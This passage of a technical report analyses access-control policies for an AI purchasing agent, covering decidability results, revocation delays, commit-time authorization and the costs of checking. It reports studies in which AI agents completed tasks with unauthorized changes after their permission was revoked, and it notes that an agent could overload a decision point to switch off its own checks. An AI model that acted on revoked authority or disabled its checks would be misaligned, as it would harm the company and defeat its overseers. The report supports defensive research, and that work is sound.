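Rajkumar and Sandhu removed the limits on object creation in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains*. If attributes have finitely many values, every policy treats two objects with the same values alike, so an analysis doesn't need to follow each object separately.

A toy game illustrates this. Every player and ball has a number from 0 to 3 and one of three colors, which makes 12 combinations. A request involves either a subject and an existing object, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of combinations, or a subject about to create something, which gives 12 more. Only these 156 situations can affect a decision, however many players and balls the game contains. Analyzing the policy's safety means determining which of them can occur.

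Rajkumar and Sandhu report that the problem is still PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time. The researchers looked for special cases that can be solved efficiently, but found only very restrictive ones.

The result also covers some attribute-based access control. In *Safety of ABACα Is Decidable*, Ahmed and Sandhu translated ABACα, a small attribute-based model, into UCON with finite attributes while preserving the answers to safety questions. In ABACα, only users can create subjects, and only an administrator outside the model can create users. If the company models its agents as subjects, a person can therefore start any number of them, but they can't start sub-agents. If it models them as users, the number of agents is fixed.

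Even in UCON, finite attributes cannot fully describe sub-agents. A sub-agent can have the role "sub-agent" and the status "active", but an attribute with a fixed list of values, however long, cannot identify the agent that started it if the number of agents has no limit. Rajkumar and Sandhu give the example of a university with only two possible student identifiers, x and y. A rule that a student must choose someone else as a teammate would wrongly reject two different students who share the identifier x.

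### How one text attribute makes the problem undecidable

Allowing unlimited values makes safety undecidable even if no request creates anything. Rajkumar and Sandhu show this with the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about strings of letters. The player gets a list of pairs, each with an upper and a lower string, and chooses one or more pairs in any order, with repeats allowed. The player then joins the upper strings together and the lower strings together in that order, trying to make the two results identical. No algorithm can determine for every list whether this is possible.

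The construction turns a puzzle into a policy with a subject and an object, each with one text attribute that starts empty. Each pair in the list becomes a request that the subject may always make. Making this request appends the pair's upper string to the subject's text and its lower string to the object's text. Another request grants the right r if the two texts are equal and not empty.

For example, let pair 1 be "a" over "ab", and pair 2 be "ba" over "a":

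| Request | Subject's text | Object's text | Could the subject now obtain r? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | empty | empty | No |
| Pair 1 | a | ab | No |
| Pair 2 | aba | aba | Yes |

The subject can obtain r exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that solved the safety problem for all such policies would therefore solve every puzzle, which no algorithm can do. Anyone can solve this small case by hand, but for other lists a search may continue indefinitely without showing whether a solution exists.

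No company would write this policy on purpose, but it shows that a policy's consequences can become undecidable with only two features, text that requests can lengthen without limit and a rule that compares two such texts. A company that wants to analyze its policy should keep free text, such as an agent's notes, out of the attributes that its rules test.

### Identifiers, and why R1 and R7 are hard to combine

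Object identifiers can also take unlimited values, but they cause less difficulty because policies usually need only to copy and compare them. In their paper on identifier attributes, Rajkumar and Sandhu studied a version of UCON in which every attribute holds an identifier. A request can set an attribute only once, and policies can test only whether an attribute has a value and whether two values are equal, without arithmetic. Such policies can require two different examiners for each exam paper, or let one teacher bring in another, with no limit on how many people take part.

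Rajkumar and Sandhu present a proof that safety is decidable in this model. They argue that if one more step makes no new combination of tests true, then no later step will, so a search can stop after as many steps as the policy has combinations. This argument appears to be wrong. For example, suppose 100 agents form a chain in which each has an attribute that names the next agent. One command lets an agent that holds a mark copy it to the next agent, and another grants a right to the last agent once it holds the mark. Copying the mark from the first agent to the last takes 99 steps, after which the last agent can obtain the right. But the two commands contain fewer than 50 combinations of tests, so the search would stop too early and report that the policy is safe.

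A better proof may not exist. When each attribute can be set only once, a Turing machine can't overwrite its tape as it normally does, but it could copy the whole tape onto new objects at every step, using identifiers to link each cell to its neighbors and to its previous version. This seems to need only the tests that the model allows, in which case safety would be undecidable here too. The paper on finite attributes uses the same argument about when to stop, but its conclusion still holds because those policies are a form of Petri net, the kind of diagram that ToolFence uses, and an algorithm for the corresponding question about Petri nets has existed since 1969.

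Rajkumar and Sandhu also show that adding a single attribute with a finite set of values to the identifier model makes safety undecidable. R1 and R7 together need this combination. For R7, the system must record which agent started each sub-agent and which sub-agent received each invoice. This takes identifiers, because the number of sub-agents and invoices has no limit. For R1, it must record each supplier's status, which can change from "approved" to "removed" and back again, so requests must be able to overwrite it. Finite attributes can't express R7, and identifiers that can be set only once can't express R1. (If a removed supplier could never return, one such attribute for approval and another for removal would be enough.)

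This doesn't make the purchasing agent's policy impossible to analyze. Undecidability means that no single algorithm works for every policy in the class, and a particular policy may have a short proof. Suppose that R7's part of the policy has three commands:

- An agent can start a sub-agent, and the system records which agent started it.
- An agent can hand over an invoice that it currently holds, but only to a sub-agent that it started.
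- An agent can pay an invoice that it holds, if the supplier is approved.

At the start, the main agent holds all the invoices. Starting a sub-agent or paying an invoice doesn't change who holds them. A handover moves an invoice from an agent that already holds it to a sub-agent which that agent started. By induction on the number of steps, every invoice that a sub-agent ever holds came from the main agent through a chain of such handovers. The proof holds for any number of sub-agents, however often suppliers change status.

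The company could also limit the agent to, say, five sub-agents and 200 invoices at a time. Identifiers would then have a finite set of values, so the system would again be one of the decidable cases. The search might still be too large to finish, but the limit would probably be sensible for other reasons.

### Ongoing authorization and sub-agents

All these results for UCON concern checks before use. Zhang and colleagues left ongoing authorization for later because what happens during a use depends on which other uses are running and whether the use ends normally or through revocation. Rajkumar and Sandhu add that a single use might continue forever and create an unlimited number of objects. Their proof for finite attributes would then fail, because it requires that only finitely many states be reachable in a given number of steps.

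Rajkumar and Sandhu describe two partial results. Zhigang, Jiandong and Yuguang (2009) showed that safety is decidable for a form of ongoing authorization in which requests create no objects. Ranise and Armando (2012) translated another form into a branch of logic that has a decision procedure. Rajkumar and Sandhu describe this second form differently in their two papers. In one they say that the number of objects is finite, and in the other that requests can create passive objects, such as files. Neither form allows new active subjects, such as processes.

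Neither result covers an agent that starts sub-agents while an ongoing rule such as R3 is in force, because each sub-agent is a new active subject. The company could analyze a simpler version of its policy, in which every call is a single step and the gate checks the task's status before each call. That analysis would cover payments, but not a script that is already running when the manager revokes the task.

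### Counters, caps and revocation

Ray asks a related question, whether an agent could ever break a given rule. A rule that is impossible to break forbids nothing and is usually a mistake, so policy writers would want a tool to find such rules.

No tool can determine in advance whether each possible rule can be broken if rules can use two counters that actions raise, lower and test for zero. Ray's proof uses a Minsky machine, a program with two counters that can simulate any computer program. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter, and the other tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it is not. Ray constructs a rule that performs one instruction each time the agent acts and is broken when the program halts. A tool that could determine whether any such rule can be broken could also determine whether any program halts, which no program can do.

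A gate can still enforce this rule, because it only has to update the counters and check the result after each action. A policy can therefore work correctly on every request even though no general method can determine its consequences in advance.

Ray also describes a class of rules that a tool can analyze in PSPACE, which means the analysis needs a reasonable amount of memory but may take too long. In this class, counters can only go up, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the requested amount, with a fixed number. The class includes spending caps, quotas, a ban on sending anything after revocation, and a requirement to authenticate before access, so it covers R2 and R3.

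Two simplifications make the analysis possible. The first is to treat all values above the largest number in the tests as the same. For R2, recorded totals of 5,001 and 9,000 euros have the same consequences, and this remains true because the total never goes down. In whole euros, the tool needs only 5,002 values: 0 to 5,000, and "more than 5,000".

The second applies when each supplier has a separate cap. If a run exceeds one supplier's cap, it still exceeds that cap after all payments to other suppliers are deleted. The tool therefore has to consider only one supplier, even if the real system has thousands. Ray handles midnight similarly. A trusted clock labels each payment with its date, and each date has its own counter, so no counter has to be reset.

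A policy can easily fall outside this class, for example if refunds reduce the day's total or if the agent may never make more payments than it has received invoices. The second rule compares two counters that only go up, but the difference between them can go up or down. Ray notes that such comparisons can make rising counters as powerful as counters that can also fall. The policy's consequences can still be computed if the number of states is finite, as it is for R2 with refunds, because the total stays between 0 and 5,000 euros. The risk comes from counters that can go down and have no upper limit.

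### Decidable but slow

*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies next-generation access control (NGAC), a current standard published by the American National Standards Institute. NGAC represents users, resources and their attributes as points in a network. A user has a right over a resource if a path connects them through a link that carries that right. Commands can add or remove points and links. Tan and colleagues call a system safe if no sequence of commands gives any user new access to anything, which is stricter than ruling out one particular new permission.

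If each command makes one change, and the set of all users, resources and attributes that could ever exist is finite, then deciding whether a system is safe is coNP-complete. If a system is unsafe, a list of commands can prove it, and a computer can check that list quickly. But no known algorithm can quickly find such a list, or confirm that none exists, in every case.

The proof turns a coloring puzzle into an access policy. The puzzle is to decide whether each point in a network can be given one of three colors so that no two linked points share a color. In the policy, a path from the user to the resource has to pass through a red, green or blue attribute for each point of the puzzle. Conditions on the commands prevent two linked points from using the same color. The user can gain access if and only if such a coloring exists, so a fast way to check safety would also solve the puzzle quickly,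 which computer scientists have long regarded as hard.

Tan and colleagues also offer an algorithm that is much faster than trying every subset of the conditional links, although it needs further assumptions about the commands. It lists the largest sets of links that can exist together and looks for a new path in each. With 60 conditional links, there are about 10¹⁸ subsets to try, while the algorithm checks at most 3²⁰ sets, or about 3.5 billion.

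It comes close to this maximum when the links fall into small groups that exclude one another, and such groups are common. A school may require that nobody be a teacher, a student and a staff member at once. A company may forbid the same person to prepare and authorize a payment, a standard protection against fraud that also makes the policy harder to analyze. Tan and colleagues did not test the algorithm on real policies, so it is not known how often the worst case occurs in practice.

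### Whether undecidability matters in practice

Li and Tripunitara argue that researchers have overstated undecidability. They call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable in discretionary access control, where the owner of a file or other object decides who else may use it. They suggest that the myth arose because people confused discretionary access control with the 1976 model of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman. That model can express systems in which nobody controls anything, and it cannot naturally express some ordinary ownership rules. A proof that safety is undecidable in the 1976 model is therefore little evidence that it is undecidable in discretionary systems.

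They support this with an algorithm for the scheme of Graham and Denning, which they believe to be the first discretionary scheme proposed. Subjects in this scheme can create objects without limit, grant rights, pass on rights they received with permission to share them, and transfer ownership. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the input size, which is manageable for many real systems. Doubling the size of the system makes the analysis take about eight times as long.

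The argument is convincing for discretionary access control, but it doesn't apply to UCON. The Graham-Denning scheme has a fixed set of commands for granting and removing rights, whereas UCON lets the policy author choose the attributes, tests and updates. Still, the broader point seems right that a company that needs to analyze its policy can choose a language that permits the analysis, and its rules may not need all of UCON's features.

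Other tools do an incomplete search. Rajkumar and Sandhu mention Mohawk, which looks for errors in role-based policies, including combinations of administrators' actions that give someone a role they should not have. It works partly by checking sequences of actions up to a limited length. If such a search finds a harmful sequence, the company can correct the policy, but if it finds none, longer sequences may still be harmful unless the tool can also prove that it has covered them all. Such a search would find the flaw in the rules for trial suppliers after only a few steps.

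Tools for Cedar, the language that AWS AgentCore Policy uses, answer a narrower question. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a program to translate policies into logical formulas. An automatic solver can then compare two versions of a policy over every possible request and every combination of attribute values. It might prove that a new version permits nothing that the old one refused, or that no request to pay a removed supplier can succeed. If the claim is false, the solver can produce a request that disproves it. This is far more thorough than testing examples and suits a company that often changes its rules.

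But the proof concerns one decision at a time. A Cedar policy reads attributes and returns an answer, while other software changes the attributes. The solver could correctly prove that the agent can pay only approved suppliers, or trial suppliers up to 100 euros. The proof would not show that three small payments turn a trial supplier into an approved one, because that rule is in the software that maintains the register. To find the problem, the company would have to describe how each tool call changes the register and analyze those changes together with the policy. This is a modest amount of work for an agent with a few payment tools, but if the agent can run its own scripts, nobody can list all the changes in advance, and the analysis covers only the ones that someone wrote down.

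## Revocation during a task and the time that checking costs

R3 forbids the purchasing agent to do anything after the manager revokes its task, but a gate can enforce this only once it receives the revocation. In a deployed system, the revocation often arrives late. One service may store the task's status, another may run the gate, and the bank that moves the money is a third. Until the gate receives the revocation, the agent holds a stale permission, and its payments look correct in the gate's log.

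The gate can detect a revocation sooner by checking the status more often, but each check takes time, and the agent usually has to wait for it.

### How many actions a late revocation allows

The figures here are invented to show the calculation. An agent acts once every two seconds. The gate rechecks its permission once a minute, and the result takes two seconds to reach the gate, a delay known as propagation. The number of actions the agent can take after the revocation is:

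(wait until the next recheck + propagation) ÷ time between actions

At worst, the manager revokes the task just after a recheck. The gate then learns of it 62 seconds later, and the agent can take 62 ÷ 2 = 31 actions in the meantime. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the average wait for the next recheck is 30 seconds, which allows 32 ÷ 2 = 16 actions. Other arrangements, with the same agent, give these results:

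| Arrangement (illustrative) | Longest delay | Actions at worst | Actions on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-hour credential that nobody rechecks | 3,600 s | 1,800 | 900 |
| A recheck every minute, 2 s propagation | 62 s | 31 | 16 |
| A recheck every 10 seconds, 2 s propagation | 12 s | 6 | 3.5 |
| An immediate message to the gate, 2 s propagation | 2 s | 1 | 1 |
| A check in the same step as each commit | 0 s | 0 | 0 |

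Ten sub-agents working at the same pace could take 310 actions in 62 seconds. For payments, R2 limits the damage, because the agent can't spend more than what remains of its 5,000 euros, however late the revocation arrives. A company that can't get the delay below a minute could lower the cap instead. Emails have no such cap unless the company adds one.

The gate needs fresher facts for some actions than for others. In the risk-based method that Lazouski developed for grid computing, an attribute's value becomes less certain as time passes since the monitor last read it. The monitor weighs the harm of wrongly allowing access against the harm of wrongly ending it, and fetches a new value when the risk becomes too great. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent's gate could reread the task's status before a payment of 4,000 euros but accept a status half a minute old when the agent opens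 an invoice. Lazouski left realistic estimates of the probabilities and harms to later research, and a company would have to make its own.

### Why a check just before the action can be too late

Suppose the gate rereads the task's status before every payment. It finds the status "active", the manager revokes the task a hundredth of a second later, and the payment service then sends the money. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Checking closer to the time of payment makes the failure rarer, but it remains possible as long as the check and the payment are separate steps.

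In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested several defenses against such a late revocation. An agent had approval to change a support ticket, and the approval and the ticket were stored in separate services. The approval service revoked the approval after the defense checked it but before the ticket changed. Two defenses that reread the approval before the change still let it through in all 15 of their runs. Another defense checked, in the same step as the write, that the ticket had not changed. It also let the change through in all 15 runs, because the revocation had changed only the approval.

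Deployed products have had related flaws. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In five cases, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed. For example, a user approved running a script, someone rewrote the script, and the agent ran the new version under the old approval. In another case, a queued action ran after the policy had become stricter.

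In the other 12 cases nothing had changed, but the approval never covered what the product did. One product displayed a command without some of its arguments and then ran the full command, and another ran a command on a different machine from the one the user had approved. More recent information would not have prevented any of these flaws. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the set shows that such flaws occur in real products but not how common they are.

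Two popular agent frameworks, LangChain (in its approval feature) and OpenHands, also run an approved call without rereading the approval or the state of the object. Santos-Grueiro had LangChain agents wait for approval while the facts changed. The standard software then made all 28 writes presented for approval, though none still had valid authority. A version with added checks refused all 28.

An agent can also make its own permission stale. In another LangChain test, each of five models proposed two changes to the same ticket at once, and the approver accepted both based on version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. With all five models, the standard software made the second change anyway.

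### Five kinds of evidence for one effect

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, under which an effect may happen only if at least one complete, current justification covers it at the moment of commit. A justification contains five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Question | Example for a payment by the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Has someone with the authority permitted exactly this effect, and is the permission still in force? | The manager's approval of the payment |
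| Premises | Are the facts that the permission relied on still true? | The invoice is still the version the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Have the necessary earlier steps finished? | The comparison with the order is complete |
| Binding | Does the request match the permitted effect? | The payee, amount and invoice number are the same |
| Eligibility | May the agent still act in this way? | Nobody has revoked the task or canceled the sub-agent |

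Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three are optional, since some actions don't depend on earlier steps or changing facts.

Different services often hold this evidence, and Santos-Grueiro shows why it is unsafe to check it by asking each service whether its part is current. The original example is a support ticket, but an invoice works the same way. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a 400-euro invoice. The supplier then corrects the amount to 4,000 euros, which creates version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8 and later withdraws it, but forgets to withdraw approval 3.

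| | Is the grant in force? | Is the invoice version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it covers version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the manager withdrew it | Yes, it covers version 8 |
| Grant from approval 3 with the version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes |

Neither approval permits the payment. But a gate that looks separately for any live grant and any current version finds both, and pays 4,000 euros that nobody currently approves. No one has to forge anything for this to happen, because each fact is authentic and up to date. The two ways of checking differ only in the order of two logical symbols:

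safe: ∃J ∀k holds(J, k)

unsafe: ∀k ∃J holds(J, k)

J is a justification, k is a kind of required evidence, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the safe version, a single justification must supply every required kind of evidence. To enforce this, each service signs its evidence together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the gate rejects any combination of evidence from different justifications. If one justification becomes invalid, the agent can still act as long as another complete one remains. For example, if two managers had each approved version 8 and one withdrew their approval, the agent could still pay.

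Pooling appears only in test cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 advisories describes it. But it could easily become a real problem in a company that builds its gate from separate services for approvals, invoices and tasks.

### Joining the check to the commit

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's prototype, sits in front of the service that produces the effect. It collects the signed evidence, selects one complete justification and passes the request on. This first check is provisional, and the service checks the authority again in the same indivisible step that produces the effect, for example inside the database transaction that writes a change. The service therefore refuses the request if a revocation comes before this step, but a later revocation can't prevent the effect.

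A single transaction is impossible if one service stores the approval and another makes the change. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permission that covers one exact effect and expires after a set time. The second service uses up the reservation in the same step as the change. In the ticket test, this arrangement blocked the change after a late revocation in all 15 runs, because the approval service did not issue reservations for revoked approvals.

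If the manager revokes the task just after the approval service has issued a reservation, the agent can still use the reservation until it expires. Santos-Grueiro proves that this delay is at most τ + 2ε, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error of either service's clock. With a lifetime of 10 seconds and nearly exact clocks, a payment could go out about 10 seconds after the revocation. To improve on this limit, the company would need reservations it can cancel, or a commit that both services carry out together.

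A computer has checked the proofs that every effect in this model has a complete justification. The proofs assume that every protected effect passes through the service's check, that the policy lists every fact that matters, and that the services issuing evidence are honest. The second assumption seems the hardest to meet for the purchasing agent, because undeclared dependencies cause the same problem here as with Shajari's authority versions.

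A company might not need new software to select a justification. Santos-Grueiro wrote the same requirements as a single policy in Cedar, a language for access rules, and the policy gave the same answer as CommitGate in all 30 test cases. Other code still had to find out which evidence was current, and only the payment service can make the check part of the payment.

### What agents do after a revocation

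A slow gate would matter less if agents noticed revocations and stopped. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 office and software tasks and told them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions it depended on still held. In each run, something changed after the agent had begun, such as the approval, the version of a record or the status of the agent's branch of the work. Some agents got no signal, some got a factual notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. Nothing blocked unauthorized changes in these runs. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with the agent completing the task by making an unauthorized change.

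| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests, including harmless ones.

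In 22 of the 36 runs, the tools the agent used for its work could not have revealed the change in authority, so the first column doesn't show that the agents ignored their instructions. In the other 14, the tools could have revealed it, and most models still completed more than half of those tasks without authority. The notices worked well for the three strongest models but less well for Qwen, mainly because Qwen often sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. A status tool helped only the model that used it regularly.

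It therefore makes sense to send the manager's revocation to the agent as well as the gate, so that the agent can stop early or look for another way to finish. But a revocation can always come after the agent last checks for one, so notifying the agent can't replace the check at commit.

The usual measures of success can miss unauthorized changes. Santos-Grueiro also ran three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, and revoked the agent's permission just before its first change. Without protection, the five models made unauthorized changes in 13 of 15 runs, and all 13 counted as full successes under the benchmark's scoring. That scoring checks only the final contents of the database, which matched what the customer had asked for.

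In a more realistic test, agents running on OpenHands fixed two old bugs in a real software library, tested the code and published it. A release service granted separate permissions for the production version and a staging (trial) version, then revoked the production permission after the agent had read it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each made four attempts in every condition. When the service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, all 12 publications with revoked permission went through. When it checked permission at commit, none of them did, and all 12 publications that still had permission succeeded. The code passed its tests every time, including when the agent no longer had permission to publish it.

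None of these agents looked up the status before first trying to publish. After the refusal, they published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in one. The instructions told them to use staging if they lost approval for production, and staging had its own valid permission, so publishing there was what the company would want. The test shows little about what an agent does when it has no permitted alternative. Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to reach the publishing step, even when nothing had changed.

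In the 18-task study, an agent could sometimes still finish a task properly after the protected service refused a change, for example by renewing an outdated approval. Each model had 42 such opportunities. GPT used 30 of them, Fable 29, Gemma 27, Sonnet 16 and Qwen 9. False blocks and correct refusals will both leave more tasks unfinished when an agent rarely recovers from a refusal.

### Where the time goes

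A check before every commit is practical only if it is fast. Each check takes time to evaluate the policy, fetch the attributes, keep the state consistent between services and, for some rules, ask a language model or a person.

Evaluating a policy takes almost no time. In the tests in *Cedar* (2024), the engine for the Cedar policy language decided requests from a document-sharing application in a median of 4 to 5 microseconds. It was 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, another common policy language, on three sample applications. These times exclude loading the data and sending the request over a network.

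Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte (2026), in *ARCADE*, measured more of the process by connecting the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL to a Cedar engine running as a separate program on the same machine. The check added about 0.06 milliseconds to a typical MySQL query, which otherwise took 1 to 5 milliseconds. On a standard business workload, MySQL completed 3.9% fewer transactions and PostgreSQL 1.3% fewer. A decision took about 1.6 milliseconds whether there were 10 policies or 10,000.

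Distance and load mattered much more. With an artificial network delay of 100 milliseconds, a query took 106 milliseconds. The engine handled 1,000 requests a second, finishing 99% of them in under 15 milliseconds. At 1,200 requests a second, a queue formed and the median query time rose to 1,044 milliseconds. If each agent took one action every two seconds, about 2,000 agents would produce 1,000 requests a second. A company with a few agents is unlikely to reach that limit, but a cloud service with many customers could.

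Fetching attributes often takes longer than evaluating the rules. On Lazouski's grid system, a program took 5,680 milliseconds to convert a music file without monitoring. With 1,489 checks of its file operations, it took 5,720 milliseconds, which adds about 0.03 milliseconds per check. When the monitor also examined the user's credentials once, the total rose to 6,130 milliseconds. That one examination took about ten times as long as all the other checks together.

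Attributes from other organizations are slower still. In Lazouski's system, a user and a computing center could negotiate which credentials the user had to show. A simple negotiation took 287 milliseconds, and one with two parallel exchanges took 708. Working out which credentials to ask for took much longer as the number of possible credentials grew, reaching about two minutes with 19. A later version of this XACML-based framework, built for cloud servers, needed about 22 milliseconds to make a decision using ten attributes in a local database, about 100 with the same attributes in one remote database, and about 350 with five remote databases. For the purchasing agent, it would help to keep the supplier register, the task's status and the daily total close to the gate.

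Keeping state consistent adds time for writing to disk and waiting for other services. CommitGate's initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that made the same decisions. The complete path, in which one service issued a reservation and another used it, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Most of that time came from the two services, and the simpler program was less than a millisecond faster on average.

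Agents that work on the same object also interfere with each other. Santos-Grueiro had 16 programs try to change one record at the same time, each with a reservation for the record's current version. In each round, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again because the first change had created a new version. If sub-agents needed a reservation for the current value of R2's daily total, most of their simultaneous payments would fail for the same reason. The atomic update that R2 needs anyway avoids this problem because it works even if the total has changed since the sub-agent asked.

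A longer reservation lifetime prevents requests from running out of time, but it also keeps a revoked permission usable for longer. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, almost no requests finished in time when one overloaded program handled all 16, even when they were for different records. More than 95% finished in time when each request had a separate program.

### Logic rules, language models and people

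Some rules require a judgment that a simple test of attributes can't make, and developers may ask a language model to make it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives by writing its policy as logic rules for an automatic solver, as ordinary Python code and as instructions for gpt-oss-120b, an open language model. The system first turns evidence about a tool into recorded facts, such as "reads database records" or "sends data to an outside service". It then decides whether the current task permits a call, and whether the call is dangerous in combination with earlier ones.

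All three versions decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result mainly shows that each version followed the policy as intended. The versions differed greatly in how much computation they needed. The language model read an average of 2,748 tokens (word fragments) and wrote 586 per decision. For a task with 500 calls, that comes to about 1.4 million tokens read and 293,000 written. Ravindran and Deochake describe the solver's running time as negligible but give no figure in milliseconds. They add that the effort moved to writing and testing the rules.

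Shortening the model's instructions cut its input by about half but made its decisions worse. Without the explicit rules and the list of dangerous combinations, the model got 15 of the 20 scenarios right. It wrongly blocked four and wrongly allowed one. Without its rules about combinations, the Python version allowed four dangerous sequences.

ToolGuardian also saves time by doing the time-consuming analysis of a tool once, before any agent uses it. In a test with eight harmless and eight malicious tools, all three versions judged 14 of the 16 correctly from the tools' descriptions, records of their system calls and the results of trial runs. Adding an analysis of the source code lowered accuracy to 13 of 16 for the logic rules and the language model, and to 11 for the Python code. The source code analysis revealed powerful functions in harmless tools, and the policies rejected some of those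 tools. The company also has to repeat the analysis of a tool whenever the developer updates it.

The following table shows the total time for 500 checks over a whole task. The first three rows use round figures close to the measurements above. The 1.5 seconds for a language model is an assumption. The time for a person is the median for volunteers using the best of the four approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested.

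| Kind of check (illustrative) | Time per call | Total for 500 calls |
|---|---|---|
| A policy engine inside the same program | 0.005 ms | 2.5 ms |
| A policy engine in a separate program | 5 ms | 2.5 s |
| A reservation between two services | 50 ms | 25 s |
| A language model | 1.5 s | 12.5 min |
| A person | 33 s | 4.6 h |

An agent that makes one call every two seconds takes almost 17 minutes to make 500 calls without checks. Checking each call for 5 milliseconds adds 0.25% to that time, too little to notice, but a check of 1.5 seconds adds 75%. ActPlane's checks inside the operating system added little time, while ToolFence's extra calls to language models slowed the agent considerably.

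A slow check also reopens the gap between check and use. If a model takes 1.5 seconds to judge an email, the manager can revoke the task during that time. The gate should therefore run the model's check first and the quick tests of the task's status and the daily total last, at the commit. It can also send the model only the calls that need judgment. If one call in ten needs it, the 500 calls take about 78 seconds longer instead of 12.5 minutes.

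### Caching and revocation signals

A gate can save time by caching, which means reusing recent answers. ARCADE's database extensions store each decision under the user, the object, the action and the time context, and discard it after a set period. When someone changes a policy, the PostgreSQL version records the time of the change and ignores every decision made before it. This takes a single write and no search for the affected decisions.

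Caching suits only some of the purchasing agent's rules. The company could cache a supplier's approval under R1 for a few seconds, or for longer if a change to the register clears the cache. It should not cache a "permit" for a payment under R2, because each payment changes the total and the same answer may be wrong for the next one. Caching the task's status defeats the purpose of R3 unless a revocation clears the cache immediately. Shajari's authority versions offer a compromise, since the gate can keep an old approval and check only that its version number is current.

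In ARCADE's strictest mode, a policy change takes effect only after every connected database confirms that it has cleared its cache. If one database does not answer, the system cancels the change. This keeps the databases consistent, but when the change is a revocation, one unreachable database can leave the permission in force at all of them. Yelisetty and colleagues suggest a looser mode for companies that need high availability, in which some databases may use old decisions for a limited time. The looser mode seems safer for an urgent revocation, because it stops the agent at every database the system can reach.

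Services can also send each other a message as soon as something changes. If a gate instead checks for changes every 15 seconds, it detects a revocation after 7.5 seconds on average, even if the answer arrives instantly. Sending a message immediately avoids this wait and the many requests that would find nothing new. With CAEP, the OpenID Foundation's format for such messages, the delay depends on the services that send and receive them. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response with continuous access evaluation, a related feature of its Entra login service, but its documentation lists possible delays of up to 15 minutes. An agent that takes one action every two seconds, as in the example, could take 450 actions in that time.

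The receiver also needs time to act on a message. When an attribute changed, the XACML-based system for cloud servers re-evaluated every session that depended on it, which took about 11 seconds with 1,024 sessions. A company that shuts down a group of agents at once might have to wait that long for the last one to stop.

Messages can also get lost, and the gate can't distinguish a lost revocation from no revocation. A company that relies on messages should also set an expiry time on every permission, so that the agent loses access if the gate receives nothing for, say, a minute. The message usually stops the agent within seconds, and the expiry time limits the damage when the message doesn't arrive. For payments, the check at commit is still better than both.

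### When the decision point does not answer

Eventually the gate will request a decision and get no reply. A system that fails open then allows the action, and one that fails closed blocks it. Failing open makes every action during an outage a possible miss, and it gives attackers a reason to cause outages. An agent that could overload the decision point with requests could turn off the checks on its own actions.

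Commit-time authorization fails closed because a justification with missing evidence is incomplete. Yelisetty and colleagues also designed ARCADE so that an error can never create a permission. To test this, they cut the network connection, sent damaged replies, stopped the Cedar engine, entered wrong settings and overloaded the system. In every case the database kept its original refusal.

However, ARCADE fails closed in a narrower sense than R3 requires. The database first applies its own permissions and calls the Cedar engine only if they don't allow the request, so the engine can add permissions but not remove them. If the purchasing agent's account had an ordinary database permission to read the invoices, revoking its task in Cedar would not affect that access, with or without an outage. For revocation to work, the company would have to delete the ordinary permissions and grant everything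 through Cedar. ARCADE uses this order so that a faulty or compromised engine can't lock out legitimate users, which is sensible for a hospital but wrong for stopping an agent.

Failing closed also blocks legitimate actions during every outage, so an agent that pays suppliers will pay some invoices late. This is usually acceptable, because a company can pay an invoice an hour later but may never recover money sent to the wrong account. If an agent is halfway through linked changes to the supplier register, however, blocking the rest may leave the register in a worse state than finishing or undoing them. Steps that make things safer, such as canceling a queued payment or alerting the manager, should not depend on the decision point that has failed.

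Between the two extremes, the gate can accept the last known answer for a short time. The company might let the agent continue for 10 seconds after the gate loses contact with the task service, but only with payments of up to 100 euros. If the agent makes one payment every two seconds and its authorization is revoked during the outage, five payments totaling at most 500 euros could still go through. Whether fewer interruptions justify that risk depends on how often the service fails.

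## Rules that depend on judging what an action means

R2 and R5 are both safety properties, so in theory a gate can enforce either one. R2 needs only a running total, but for R5 the gate has to determine whether an email reveals something confidential, and no register holds that information. Suppose the purchasing agent writes to a supplier, "You would need to come in under 80,000 this time." The email has no attachment, label or company name, but it gives away Cedar's bid if Cedar bid 80,000 euros in the last tender, and is harmless if 80,000 is the published budget. Some component has to judge what the sentence means, and in current systems this is usually a language model, known as a judge.

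### Facts that are looked up, computed or judged

The attributes that a gate tests come from three kinds of source, and different people can influence each.

| Attribute | Example | Who can influence its value |
|---|---|---|
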